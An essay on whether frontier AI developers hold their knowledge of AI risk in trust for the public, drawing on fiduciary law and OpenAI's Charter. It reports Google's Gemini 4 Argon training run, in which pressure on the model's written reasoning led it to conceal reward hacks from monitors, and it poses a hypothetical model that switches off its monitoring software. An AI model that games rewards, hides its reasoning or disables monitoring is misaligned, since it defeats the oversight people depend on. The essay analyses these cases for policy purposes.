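# Do AI developers hold their knowledge of AI risk in trust for the public?

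## What a fiduciary is, and what AI developers know that the public does not

A fiduciary is a person or body that must use a power or position for another's benefit rather than its own. The standard example is a trustee, who manages property for other people. Courts also treat company directors, solicitors, agents and business partners as fiduciaries. The established categories do not include the relationship between the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the general public. Some writers argue that these companies are nevertheless in a position similar to a trustee's, because they learn things about the dangers of their systems that outsiders cannot easily find out, and outsiders have to live with the results. The issue is whether that argument works, and what the companies would owe if it did.

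### A trustee and a car seller

Suppose a woman dies and leaves £200,000 for her nine-year-old son. Her will names her brother as trustee until the boy turns eighteen. The uncle decides what to invest in, when to sell, and whether to pay for a school trip. Nobody made these choices for him in advance, and they will affect the boy's life. Lawyers call this authority discretionary power. The legal scholar Miller argues in *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* (2011) that a relationship is fiduciary when one person holds such power over another's practical interests. The other person, here the boy, is the beneficiary.

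The uncle may not lend the money to his own restaurant, or take a commission from a fund manager for investing it with them. If he also looks after a cousin's inheritance, he may not favour one child over the other. The philosopher Lange explains in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits is in breach even when the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in her conflicted judgement. In the United States she could not keep the profit either, according to the summary of the law in Boine's working paper *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023).

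He must also learn enough to invest sensibly, take advice where he lacks the skill, and review the investments when markets move. If he left everything in a current account for nine years out of laziness, he would fail the boy even though he gained nothing himself. On Lange's account, a fiduciary breaches his duty if he could acquire relevant knowledge but doesn't, even if all his decisions happen to be right.

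If a fund loses a third of its value, or the uncle turns out to own shares in a company the trust has backed, he must tell the boy's guardian, and the boy once he is old enough. He must do this without being asked, because a nine-year-old does not know what to ask.

If the same man sold used cars, he would know far more about them than his customers do. He could still ask the highest price he can get, steer people towards the model with the best margin, and keep quiet about a nearby dealer who charges less. He must not lie about the mileage, and consumer law in many places obliges him to reveal certain faults, but nobody expects him to put the buyer's interests ahead of his own. The buyer can bring a mechanic, compare prices or walk away. This is arm's-length dealing, in which each side looks after itself.

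The car seller has superior knowledge but is not a fiduciary. Power over someone is not enough either. Lange's example is the employer, who has discretionary control over things central to an employee's welfare. Boine reports four marks of a fiduciary that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel proposed. A fiduciary offers a socially useful service that takes some expertise; someone entrusts the fiduciary with property or power to perform it; doing so exposes that person to risk; and checking on the fiduciary's work costs too much. The uncle has all four. The car seller lacks the second, because the money he receives is his own, and the fourth, because a mechanic's inspection is cheap.

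### Loyalty, care and candour

The uncle owes duties of loyalty, care and candour. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary not to let their own interests, or a third party's, guide how they use a fiduciary power. The duty of care requires them to act with the skill, inquiry and caution that the position calls for. The duty of candour requires them to tell the beneficiary material facts without waiting to be asked. A fact is material if a reasonable person would think it important to the decision at hand.

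Writers classify fiduciary duties differently. Lange adds good faith as a fourth duty, which limits the purposes for which a fiduciary may use authority. Boine treats good faith as part of loyalty, and places disclosure under loyalty or care depending on the context. For knowledge of AI risk, these differences matter less than candour's dependence on care and loyalty. An uncle who never opens the statements has nothing to tell, and one with a stake to protect has a reason to give a poor account of them.

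A company can also breach a duty of loyalty without breaching a duty of care. Boine quotes the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards on the American retailer Target, whose data scientists had worked out which customers were pregnant. The customers disliked coupons that revealed this, so Target hid the baby coupons among offers for things like wine glasses and lawn-mower blades. Hartzog and Richards see no breach of a duty of care in this, and say it was legal in the United States, but they call it a clear violation of a duty of loyalty.

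### Legal duties and moral duties of the same shape

The Target example depends on the distinction between legal and moral duties. A court will enforce a legal fiduciary duty, so the boy, or someone acting for him, can sue, and a judge can make the uncle repay the loss. A moral duty may have the same content even where no court would hear the claim. People can accuse Target of disloyalty to its customers without claiming that the customers could have won a lawsuit. Trusteeship, likewise, can be a legal position or a moral analogy to one. A duty, whether moral or legal, can be called "quasi-fiduciary" if it has some fiduciary features but falls outside the recognised relationships.

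Courts have extended the range of fiduciary relationships before. Miller recounts how English judges, centuries ago, asked whether a new relationship was similar enough to that of trustee and beneficiary, and called it a "quasi-trust" when it was. Those analogies produced the established list of directors, agents, solicitors and partners. Lawyers call these relationships status-based, because belonging to a listed category is enough to make them fiduciary. Canadian judges developed a second, fact-based route, in which a court examines how a particular relationship works and asks whether it has the features of the recognised kind. Justice Dickson of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the categories of fiduciary "should not be considered closed".

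Courts have been reluctant to add to the list, and Canadian courts drew criticism for trying. The Australian judge Sir Anthony Mason joked that Canada consisted of people who owe fiduciary duties, people who are owed them, and judges who keep creating new ones. He also described the fiduciary relationship as "a concept in search of a principle", and Miller agrees that courts everywhere have lacked a settled account of it. Looking up a definition or checking the list therefore can't settle whether AI developers are fiduciaries for the public. The directors of an AI company are already on the list, but they owe their duties to the company.

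### What frontier developers know

A frontier developer is a company, such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The term follows industry usage. On its *frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind uses "frontier models" to mean its most powerful foundation models, which are large models that can be used for many purposes.

An AI developer has information about its models that nobody else has. Lange points out that users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluation procedures, monitoring systems or process for revising a model. Lange claims fiduciary duties only towards people who use an AI assistant over a long period. Boine also counts as beneficiaries the people on whom a company uses AI without their knowledge. The trusteeship argument about risk extends further, to members of the public who may never have used the product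 but would be harmed if it failed badly.

Google gave a well-documented example of this kind of knowledge in October 2026. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task, for example by rigging a test instead of fixing the program it checks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on Google's blog, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

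The figures come from a subsection more than ninety pages into Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quoted the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's output became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Anyone who judged the first model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest.

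The run was small and did not feed into any production model, so its numbers don't measure how often the released Gemini 4 Argon cheats or conceals. Because the run was separate from the product, no outsider could have found these results by testing the product. A university team could have learned the general lesson by running a similar experiment on a model whose files anyone can download, but it could not have learned that the accident had happened at Google. The public found out because Google chose to publish the results, on the day that *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's general release.

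### The argument in steps

The case for trusteeship has a simple skeleton:

1. Frontier developers hold knowledge about the risks of their models that the public needs.
2. The public cannot get that knowledge any other way.
3. Whoever holds knowledge in that position must use it for the people who depend on it.
4. So frontier developers must disclose what they know about the risks, and perhaps must act on it as well.

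Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that may be true of one finding and false of another. Premise 2 fits Google's accident better than it fits the general lesson.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a stronger moral claim than it looks. Suppose a car seller knows that a car's brakes are about to fail. Nearly everyone would agree that he must say so before the buyer drives off. But knowing this does not make him the buyer's trustee. He may still charge what he likes for the next car, and he need not look for faults that nobody has noticed. A duty to warn of serious danger is therefore much less than what the uncle owes his nephew. A defender of premise 3 must also explain why developers should conduct their inquiries and make their judgements for other people's benefit. Some defenders appeal to the public's dependence alone, others to a commitment the company has made or to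 a public role like an auditor's.

The seven questions that divide the writers on this subject bear on different steps.

| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Can anyone hold knowledge in trust? | Premise 3: nobody handed the knowledge over, as the mother handed over her money |
| How far does the public depend on developers? | Premises 1 and 2: what outsiders need, and what they can discover alone |
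| Does the public trust developers, or only rely on them? | Premise 3: whether bare reliance can create the duty |
| Can humanity and future people be beneficiaries? | Premise 3: who "the people who depend on it" are |
| Must a developer volunteer what it finds? | The conclusion: whether disclosure is owed before anyone asks |
| What happens when developers assess their own models? | Premise 3, on whose interests guide the assessment; also premise 1, since a company with a stake in the answer may know less than it thinks |
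| Does the duty stop at disclosure? | The conclusion: the words "perhaps must act" |

A sceptic may agree that developers should publish what they find but still think fiduciary language is a poor tool for making them do it.

### A hypothetical case: three runs in a thousand

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer tests an unreleased model in 1,000 runs of routine programming and office work. In 3 of them, the model switches off the monitoring software that records its actions for human reviewers. The launch is six weeks away. Nobody outside the company knows about the result, and the model has harmed no one.

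A rate of three in a thousand is hard to interpret. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 115. At the observed rate, a model that handled a million such tasks a day would switch off its monitoring 3,000 times a day. Or the tests may have been so artificial that the behaviour would never appear in real use. The company can investigate which is closer to the truth, but its future customers cannot, and they have no reason to ask because they do not know that anything happened.

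Managers who thought like the car seller would not lie about the three runs and would obey any reporting law that applied, but they could otherwise launch on schedule. Managers who thought like the uncle would have to find out why the model did it, judge whether it matters without regard to the launch date, and tell the people exposed to the risk while those people could still do something about it. They might have to postpone the launch. Managers could also do something in between, such as telling a regulator in confidence or printing the figure in a long safety report on launch day.

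## The view that dependence alone creates the duty

The managers in the hypothetical case never promised the public anything about the three runs. Defenders of the view that dependence creates the duty think this makes no difference. They hold that people owe special duties to those whose interests depend on their choices, whether or not they agreed to, so a company that alone knows about a danger owes such duties to everyone the danger could reach. They can draw on moral philosophy for the claim that dependence creates duties, but they need fiduciary law to show that these duties include loyalty as well as care.

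### Goodin on parents, promises and professionals

A special duty is one that a person owes only to certain people, such as a mother's duty to feed her children. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that a person acquires special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they are vulnerable to, or dependent on, that person's choices. He was arguing against the common view that we acquire special duties only by taking them on, as we do when we make a promise.

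Parents are a good example for his view. *Parental Responsibility*, a post about the book on the blog Ethics of Global Responsibility, reports his point that people do not generally choose their children as they choose friends or business associates. A man who never wanted a child still has a duty to feed her, even though he promised nothing, because she depends on him and will starve if nobody feeds her.

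Goodin also uses dependence to explain why promises create duties. Suppose Ann promises to drive Ben to the airport, so he doesn't book a taxi. By the morning of the flight, he depends on her. *Promises and Contracts* quotes a passage in which Goodin writes that a promise matters less as an act of will than for the expectations it creates, which become part of other people's plans. If he is right, other ways of making someone dependent should create duties too.

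Doctors and lawyers usually agree to take someone on, so their duties look easier to explain by consent. Goodin replies that dependence limits what the two sides can agree to. For example, a surgeon could not escape the duty to operate carefully by having a patient in severe pain sign it away. The blog post *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes him as saying that the most basic special responsibilities come from vulnerability "rather than some voluntary act of will".

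Anyone who is vulnerable is vulnerable to someone and to something. *The Vulnerability Principle* describes this as a relation with four terms: a person, an agent, the interest at risk, and the agent's ability to protect it. In the three-runs case, the person might be a patient in a hospital that is about to use the model to schedule treatment. The agent is the developer, the interest is the patient's health, and the ability is what the managers can do to protect it, such as delaying the launch, repairing the model or warning the hospital.

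Goodin puts great weight on the agent's ability to help. He writes that responsibilities grow with the degree to which people depend on "you (and you alone)". The blogger gives the example of a passenger who stops breathing on a plane, where the duty to help falls more heavily on a nurse than on a philosopher who can't perform resuscitation. A developer with an unpublished finding is like a nurse who is also the only person to notice that the passenger isn't breathing.

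The blogger doubts that vulnerability explains every special duty, because it may determine who needs protection but not which of several possible protectors has to provide it. If ten strong swimmers see a child drowning, her need doesn't determine which of them has to save her. This is less of a problem for an unpublished finding, since only one company has it.

The poisoned-drink case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* is more damaging to this view. A woman in a bar doesn't know that someone has poisoned her drink, but the man on the next stool does. He has to tell her, but according to *Special Obligations* this isn't a special duty. Anyone who knew would owe her the same warning because she is a person in danger, and his seat and his knowledge only put him in a position to carry out a duty that everyone owes to everyone. If the developer is in the same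 position, it must warn people about the three runs, just as the car seller must mention the brakes, but this has little to do with trusteeship. *Special Obligations* concedes that the line between general and special duties is hard to draw. Anyone who draws it has to explain why a person's position, such as being the only one who knows, isn't itself a status that creates a special duty.

Goodin has less reason to worry about this, because he thinks general and special duties come from the same source. But it matters a good deal for trusteeship. His principle supports a duty to protect people, and a defender of trusteeship still has to argue from that duty to a duty of loyalty.

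### Weinrib on discretion and Wilson's three marks

The legal scholar Ernest Weinrib offered a possible basis for this view in *The Fiduciary Obligation* (1975). A fiduciary has discretion over someone else's affairs, and that person's interests depend on how the fiduciary uses that discretion. Weinrib called the fiduciary obligation the law's "blunt tool" for controlling it.

The rule has to be strict because courts are bad at judging discretion directly. If a driver hits someone, witnesses and skid marks may show that he was going too fast. But if the uncle sells the boy's shares to his own company, a judge can seldom tell whether he did it for the boy's benefit or his own. The law therefore forbids him to be on both sides of the sale, even at a fair price. The three runs raise the same difficulty. If the managers conclude that the tests were artificial and launch on time, an outsider can't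 tell whether they reached that conclusion because of the evidence or because they wanted to meet the launch date.

Justice Bertha Wilson turned this idea about discretion into a test in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Frame v. Smith and Smith* (1987). After Richard Frame and his wife separated, she got custody of their three children and courts gave him access. But she moved the children from Manitoba to Ontario and then to Colorado, diverted his letters and gifts, and changed their surname and religion. He sued her, and the majority dismissed the claim because Ontario's family legislation had its own scheme for enforcing access and because such lawsuits would not be in children's interests. Wilson, dissenting alone, would have let him sue for breach of fiduciary duty if the case would not harm the children.

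So the list of marks comes from a losing opinion, although later judges of the same court adopted it. Wilson found that fiduciary relationships tend to have three features:

1. One person has room to decide how to use some power.
2. That person can act alone, without the other's agreement, in ways that change the other's legal position or practical welfare.
3. The other person is "peculiarly vulnerable" to how the power is used.

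She offered these as a "rough and ready guide". The interests at stake need not be financial, since Frame had lost time with his children. Physical safety should therefore count as well.

A developer has discretion over whether to publish a risk finding. It could publish the finding, warn its largest customers, run another 10,000 tests, or keep quiet. A reporting law with a fixed deadline would remove much of its discretion over whether to disclose the finding, but less of its discretion over how to describe it.

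Developers can also affect other people's interests without asking anyone. If they warn the hospital, it can keep its activity logs on a separate system that the model cannot reach. Otherwise, its patients bear a risk that the hospital could have reduced. Silence does most of its harm when the company also launches the model. If the company shelved the model for good, the patients would lose little by not hearing about the risk. Launching the model creates the danger, and the company's control over the information largely determines whether anyone else can guard against it.

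Vulnerability varies more from person to person. A bank with a security team can test the model and limit what it can touch. A patient can't, and may not know that the hospital uses it. How far the public depends on developers is therefore a factual question about how many people are in the patient's position. The word "peculiarly" also raises a puzzle, because if a launch exposes fifty million people to the same fault, none of them seems peculiarly vulnerable. The sensible reading compares how vulnerable a person is to one company with how vulnerable she is to everybody else. With respect to this fault, the patient is vulnerable to this developer and to no other.

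On Wilson's marks, then, the developer is a plausible fiduciary, at least towards people who can neither check the model nor avoid it.

### Miller's refinement: power as authority

Miller's theory makes this much less certain. Wilson relied on both power and vulnerability, whereas Miller bases the duty solely on discretionary power over another's practical interests. Inequality, dependence and vulnerability still matter, but as results of that power. A rich, clever beneficiary of a trust is vulnerable to the trustee because the trustee controls the money, however well the beneficiary looks after himself otherwise. A penniless widow is vulnerable to nearly everyone she deals with, but this doesn't make any of them her fiduciary.

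Miller then distinguishes three meanings of "power". A cleaner with a key to the safe has access to the owner's interests. A newspaper columnist whose articles move share prices has influence over investors' interests. The uncle has authority, because when he sells the boy's shares, the sale binds the boy. Miller argues that only authority is fiduciary power. People can acquire access or influence by luck, but fiduciary relationships begin deliberately, through an agreement, an undertaking or a law. Many people may also have influence over the same person at once, and influence alone gives no reason to hold any of them specially responsible for her.

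Authority permits acts that would otherwise be wrong. A stranger who sold the boy's shares would be stealing. The uncle may sell them because the mother owned the money and her will gave him her power to manage it. On Miller's account, this power still belongs to the boy, as a means to his ends. An uncle who uses it for his own benefit has taken something of the boy's, even if the investments do well. This neatly explains why fiduciaries owe loyalty while drivers owe only care.

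Withholding a risk finding does not look like an exercise of this kind of authority, because the managers need nobody's permission to keep test results in the company's files. Keeping quiet may still be wrong if people will get hurt, but that is because it breaks a duty to warn, not because the managers have misused something the public handed to them. A driver chooses how fast to go, can injure a pedestrian without consulting anyone, and leaves her little chance to protect herself. He must take care not to hit her, but he doesn't have to choose his route for her benefit. Miller would class both the driver's and the developer's capacity to affect people as influence.

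A defender can answer that the managers do more than keep a secret. By launching after the three runs, they also decide that the remaining risk is acceptable for people who had no say in it, and such decisions normally belong to the people who bear the risk or to their governments. This is a good complaint, but it is not obviously about disloyalty. If nobody gave the managers authority to make that decision, Miller's theory implies that they have taken a power that was never theirs, which is closer to trespass than to breach of trust.

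The law could change this. Miller accepts that a statute can make someone a fiduciary, as statutes in most countries do for company directors. If a legislature let developers certify their own models as safe enough for public use, it would give them an authority they now lack, and the case for loyalty would be much stronger. Miller also accepts that the law can treat an unwilling parent as a fiduciary without any undertaking. This exception is Goodin's favourite case, but a defender of the dependence view would have difficulty extending it to developers, because a parent has authority over a child, such as deciding where she goes to school and whether she has an operation, and a developer has no comparable authority over a hospital patient.

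The other option is to reject Miller's definition. Wilson's own words cover anyone with the power to affect another's practical interests, and a moral duty need not follow the technicalities of legal authority. But this wider reading makes far too many people fiduciaries.

### The overbreadth objection

Within the limits of the contract and employment law, an employer alone decides who gets which shifts, who gets a pay rise and who loses their job. These decisions can determine whether a family keeps its home, and some workers have no realistic alternative. All three of Wilson's marks are present, yet courts generally do not treat employers as their workers' fiduciaries. A firm that closes an unprofitable shop may treat its staff badly, but it does not betray a trust by considering its own losses.

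| | Uncle as trustee | Employer | Driver | Developer with an unpublished finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope for discretion | Which investments to hold | Shifts, pay rises, dismissals | Speed and route | Whether, when and whom to tell |
| Unilateral effect on others' interests | Yes | Yes, within contract and law | Yes | Yes, mainly together with the launch |
| Special vulnerability | Yes | Often | Yes, for people on the road | Yes, for people who cannot check or avoid the model |
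| Authority in Miller's sense | Yes, from the mother's will | No, the employer uses its own legal rights | No | No |
| Usual legal status | Fiduciary | Not a fiduciary | Not a fiduciary | Not a fiduciary towards the public |

Canadian judges have recognised that dependence alone does not make a relationship fiduciary. Justice Sopinka adopted Wilson's list in *Lac Minerals*, a 1989 dispute between two mining companies, but warned that a relationship can be fiduciary without all three marks, and can have them without being fiduciary (quoted in *Contracting fiduciary relationships*, by the legal research company Alexi). Justice La Forest, who was readier than Sopinka to find fiduciary duties, observed in *Hodgkinson v. Simms* (1994) that people are vulnerable in many relationships that the law handles in other ways. In *Galambos v. Perez* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a bookkeeper's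 claim that "power-dependency" made her employer her fiduciary (summarised by practicePRO).

*Fiduciaries Then and Now* (Cambridge Law Journal, 2021) argues more generally against merging fiduciaries with other holders of power, because the two groups owe significantly different duties of loyalty.

Goodin can accept that very many people have special responsibilities, because on his view responsibilities come in degrees. An employer owes something to workers who depend on it, and owes more to those who depend on it more. Loyalty is harder to adjust to the degree of dependence. The uncle may not buy the boy's shares for himself, and it would be odd to say that he may buy a few if the boy is only moderately dependent.

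Defenders of the dependence view therefore need to say what separates the developer from the employer. The best candidates are the developer's exclusive knowledge, the size of the stakes, and the lack of any exit for the people at risk. A worker usually knows roughly what the job is like and can ask colleagues or a union about it, while nobody outside the company can ask about three runs they have never heard of. A bad employer can ruin several hundred lives, and a model that switches off its own monitoring might do damage on a much larger scale. Workers can resign, even if doing so causes them great hardship, but a patient can't escape the effects of software her hospital bought, and someone who has never used an AI product can't avoid the risk by giving one up.

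These differences are real, but none of them alone turns care into loyalty. The driver of a petrol tanker must take far more care than a cyclist because the stakes are higher, but he isn't a trustee for the people he passes. People who live under a flight path can't easily leave, and the airline may still run its timetable for profit. Exclusivity ends when the company publishes. The poisoned-drink case combines all three features. Only the man on the next stool knows about the poison, the woman's life is at stake, and she can't avoid a danger she doesn't know about, yet he owes her only a warning.

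The bar example doesn't involve a hard judgement. Suppose the owner of a private dam has an inspection report showing a crack. Nobody else has seen the report, and several thousand people live downstream. If the crack is plainly dangerous, the owner must warn them and repair it, and we can say so without calling him a trustee. Now suppose the crack may be harmless. One engineer would drain the reservoir tomorrow and another would look again in a year. The people downstream now depend on the owner's judgement as well as his honesty, and his judgement is of little use to them if he bases it on the cost of repairs.

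Weinrib's reason for loyalty applies here, even though the owner has no authority over the town in Miller's sense. Nobody downstream can check whether he read the report fairly, so it is reasonable to require him to assess the crack without regard to what the repairs would cost him, or to let somebody independent assess it. This quasi-fiduciary duty covers only deciding what the report means and whom to tell. He may still sell his electricity at whatever price he likes.

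The three runs are much more like the doubtful crack than the poisoned drink. The managers have to decide whether the tests were artificial, whether such an uncertain failure rate is tolerable, and whether the finding justifies a six-week delay. They will face similar questions about the next model, whereas the man in the bar has nothing more to do once he has spoken. They also choose which tests to run, so the public depends on them for findings that don't exist yet. This view's best ground for loyalty is that outsiders continue to depend on a judgement they can't check. That dependence supports a duty to assess and report danger without favouring the company, but gives much less support to a duty to run the whole business for the public's benefit.

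Even the narrow duty might follow from a strict enough duty of care. That duty could also require the dam owner to bring in an independent engineer, because no careful person would rely on his own opinion with so much money at stake. When care and loyalty both require the inspection, calling the owner a fiduciary adds a reason for it but gives the town no extra protection. The two duties give different results if the owner judges the crack himself, with the repair bill in mind, and happens to be right. He has harmed nobody, and only a duty of loyalty explains why the people downstream would still have a grievance.

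## The view that only an undertaking creates the duty

Many judges and legal scholars would say the dam owner isn't a fiduciary because he never agreed to judge the crack on anyone's behalf. They hold that people take on a duty of loyalty only by giving an undertaking, an express or implied commitment to act in someone else's interest. Dependence can make such a commitment valuable, as Ben's dependence made Ann's promise valuable, but it can't replace one. If this view is right, whether AI developers hold their knowledge in trust depends on what they have committed to do, and for whom.

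### Edelman on loyalty as part of a promise

James Edelman, an Australian judge, set out this view in his 2010 article *When Do Fiduciary Duties Arise?* According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, he argued that fiduciary duties are express or implied terms of voluntary undertakings. On his account, courts do not impose these duties from outside, and nobody acquires them just by belonging to a category such as solicitor or trustee.

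On this account, the uncle owes loyalty because he accepted the job. Edelman (2013), in *The Role of Status in the Law of Obligations*, cites Lord Eldon's reasoning from 1802 that a man who becomes a trustee undertakes, at the same time, not to manage the property for his own advantage. The terms of the undertaking can vary. If the mother's will had allowed the uncle to buy the boy's shares at the market price, he could do so, because he would never have undertaken not to. Edelman thinks this explains why different fiduciaries owe different duties, which would be hard to explain if the duties came from a fiduciary's title alone.

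Edelman asks what a reasonable person would make of the fiduciary's conduct, not what the fiduciary secretly intended. A person's job or office helps to answer that. A solicitor who says "leave it with me" to someone who has brought her a house sale has probably undertaken to protect his interests, while a man at the next table in a café who says the same words probably hasn't.

The beneficiary need not trust the fiduciary, or even know about him. Edelman quotes an English judge who observed that a trust's beneficiary might not yet be born. So a developer could give an undertaking to people who have never read it.

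He is stricter about what the undertaking must contain. Loyalty describes how someone must perform a task, so a court has to ask what the task is. The uncle's task is to manage £200,000, but a company that promised only to be loyal to mankind would not have taken on any task.

Other lawyers disagree with Edelman. The Jotwell reviewer, Thomas Gallanis, points out that English lawyers usually explain a trustee's duties by the property he holds. Gallanis also wanted some discussion of constructive trusts, in which the law makes a person hold property for someone else whether or not he undertook to. *Fiduciary duties and voluntary undertakings* (Conaglen 2013) rejects Edelman's theory and argues that another account explains the doctrine better. Conaglen has argued elsewhere that fiduciary duties protect the performance of a person's other duties by keeping temptation away from him. A defender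 of the dependence view could borrow this account, because the dam owner has a duty to warn the town of real danger and the repair bill tempts him to perform it badly.

Parents' duties are hard for Edelman to explain, because a father who never wanted his child has promised her nothing. But he limits his theory to duties that judges developed, and accepts that a legislature can create others.

### A bookkeeper's loans

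The leading Canadian case on undertakings concerned Estela Perez, the part-time bookkeeper and office manager for Michael Galambos, a lawyer in British Columbia. His firm also did a few legal jobs for her without charge, including two mortgage transactions. When the firm ran short of money, she put in her own, often without telling him, according to *Galambos v. Perez* by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. He promised to repay her and kept saying that things would improve, but he went bankrupt in 2004 and she lost about $200,000. She sued, hoping that his professional insurer would pay.

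The trial judge dismissed her claim, but in 2008 the British Columbia Court of Appeal awarded her the full $200,000. The court compared her to the patient in *Norberg v. Wynrib*, a 1992 case about a doctor who supplied drugs to an addicted woman in exchange for sex. Galambos knew more about the law than Perez did, and knew when someone needed professional financial advice. She admired and trusted him. The court concluded that she could reasonably expect him to act in her interests, and that this made him her fiduciary even though he had never agreed to be one.

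All nine judges who heard the final appeal disagreed with the Court of Appeal. The headnote to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Perez v. Galambos et al* (2009) gives three reasons. The Court of Appeal had no good ground for overturning the trial judge's finding that Perez wasn't vulnerable. She probably knew more about her employer's finances than he did, as PracticePRO (2010) notes in its summary of the trial. Galambos had no discretion over her interests, because she decided each time whether to lend.

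The third reason was the lack of an undertaking. Justice Cromwell wrote for the court that a person owes fiduciary duties only after undertaking, expressly or by implication, to act loyally, and he refused to make an exception for relationships of power and dependence. York University's commentary *Galambos v Perez* (2009) explains that Perez's expectation, however reasonable, could not substitute for an undertaking.

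The case is a weak test of the dependence view, because Perez was barely dependent. The hospital patient, who can't check the model and doesn't know that anyone uses it, is much more dependent. But Cromwell stated his rule for every case, so a Canadian patient who proved all three of Justice Wilson's marks would still lose if the developer had given no undertaking. The same court confirmed the rule in a 2011 case about elderly care residents, and Bennett Jones' *Fiduciary Law and the Constructive Trust* (2012) describes the two decisions as narrowing the law.

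McCarthy Tétrault reduces *Galambos* to two requirements. The fiduciary must have a discretionary power that it can use alone to affect the other person's interests, and must have undertaken to use that power in the other person's best interests. A developer with an unpublished finding arguably meets the first requirement, so the remaining question is whether it has given such an undertaking.

### Undertakings that nobody puts into words

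Few people expressly undertake to be loyal to someone, so courts often have to infer the undertaking. In *Roussy v. Savage* (2019), a British Columbia judge said courts may consider professional norms, common practice in the industry, and whether the alleged fiduciary induced the other person to rely on its loyalty. Alexi's *What is the fiduciary obligation of an individual to perform certain services* reproduces the passage.

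Professional norms don't help much here, because AI developers have no equivalent of the profession that can strike off a solicitor for disloyalty. Industry practice helps a little more, because frontier developers commonly publish safety reports on their models. But a company that publishes a report when it launches a product has promised, at most, to keep publishing them. Google's account of its training accident was candid, but no reasonable reader would conclude from it that Google had agreed to put the reader's interests ahead of its own.

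The last consideration, induced reliance, is the basis of Lange's argument about AI assistants. He argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary by giving an undertaking, not by having control over someone's welfare. The developer gives this undertaking through the product's design. An assistant built for advice or companionship is attentive, always available and apparently concerned for the user, which invites the user to rely on the company that maintains it. Lange adds that courts typically hold people to undertakings of this kind even when the contract disclaims them.

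He uses three factors to judge how strong the undertaking is:

- what the developer built the assistant for;
- how much it invites the user to disclose and personalise;
- how long it is meant to be used.

A file converter would score low on all three. A companion app would score high, and Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant also qualifies if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal details. Once a product crosses the threshold, its developer owes all four fiduciary duties, which become more demanding as the undertaking grows stronger.

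One objection is that sellers are friendly too, and a car seller who remembers the names of a customer's children doesn't thereby become her trustee. But Edelman cites an Australian decision in which a financial firm took on fiduciary duties once it was more than a "mere salesman" and started to advise. Many people now ask an AI assistant for advice they would otherwise get from a professional, and Lange's argument is reasonable for those uses.

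The duty doesn't extend to the general public, and Lange doesn't claim that it does, because he treats fiduciary duties as duties to specific beneficiaries. Suppose a woman talks to an assistant every evening about managing her diabetes, and the hospital that treats her schedules its clinics with the same developer's model. As a user, she could argue that the developer must tell her about the three runs if the fault might affect her conversations or her data. She couldn't make that argument as a patient, because the developer designed nothing to win patients' confidence and the hospital bought its software at arm's length. Lange also requires the other party to rely on the undertaking, and a patient can't rely on a company she doesn't know is involved.

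A duty to the general public would therefore need a commitment that a developer made to the general public.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI made such an undertaking in 2018. Its Charter, which sets out principles for pursuing its mission, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter also commits OpenAI to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, and to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first.

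The Charter partly answers Edelman's question, "loyalty to do what?" OpenAI committed to using any influence over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. It was much less definite about what it would tell people. It expected to publish less of its research over time, for safety and security reasons, and expected sharing safety research to become more important. Those expectations aren't a promise to report, for example, that a particular model switched off its monitoring in 3 runs out of 1,000.

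In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which restated the mission but did not mention the Charter, a fiduciary duty or the promise to help a rival. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared the Charter and the new statement as older and newer versions of the same document, which could suggest that OpenAI had dropped the fiduciary sentence.

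OpenAI's Charter is best read as a commitment that the company hasn't withdrawn but no longer emphasises. It was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and OpenAI had agreed with two state governments to keep using it. In the document setting out OpenAI's new principles, Altman promised to be open about when, how and why the principles change, but he did not explain how the new ones relate to the old. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that it stood by its promise to help a rival.

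The agreements with the states came out of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary. It proposed to end the nonprofit's control, then dropped the plan. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) told California's Attorney General that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns.

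The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed in October 2025 not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, on conditions. Directors of the new corporation must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The corporation must also use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries".

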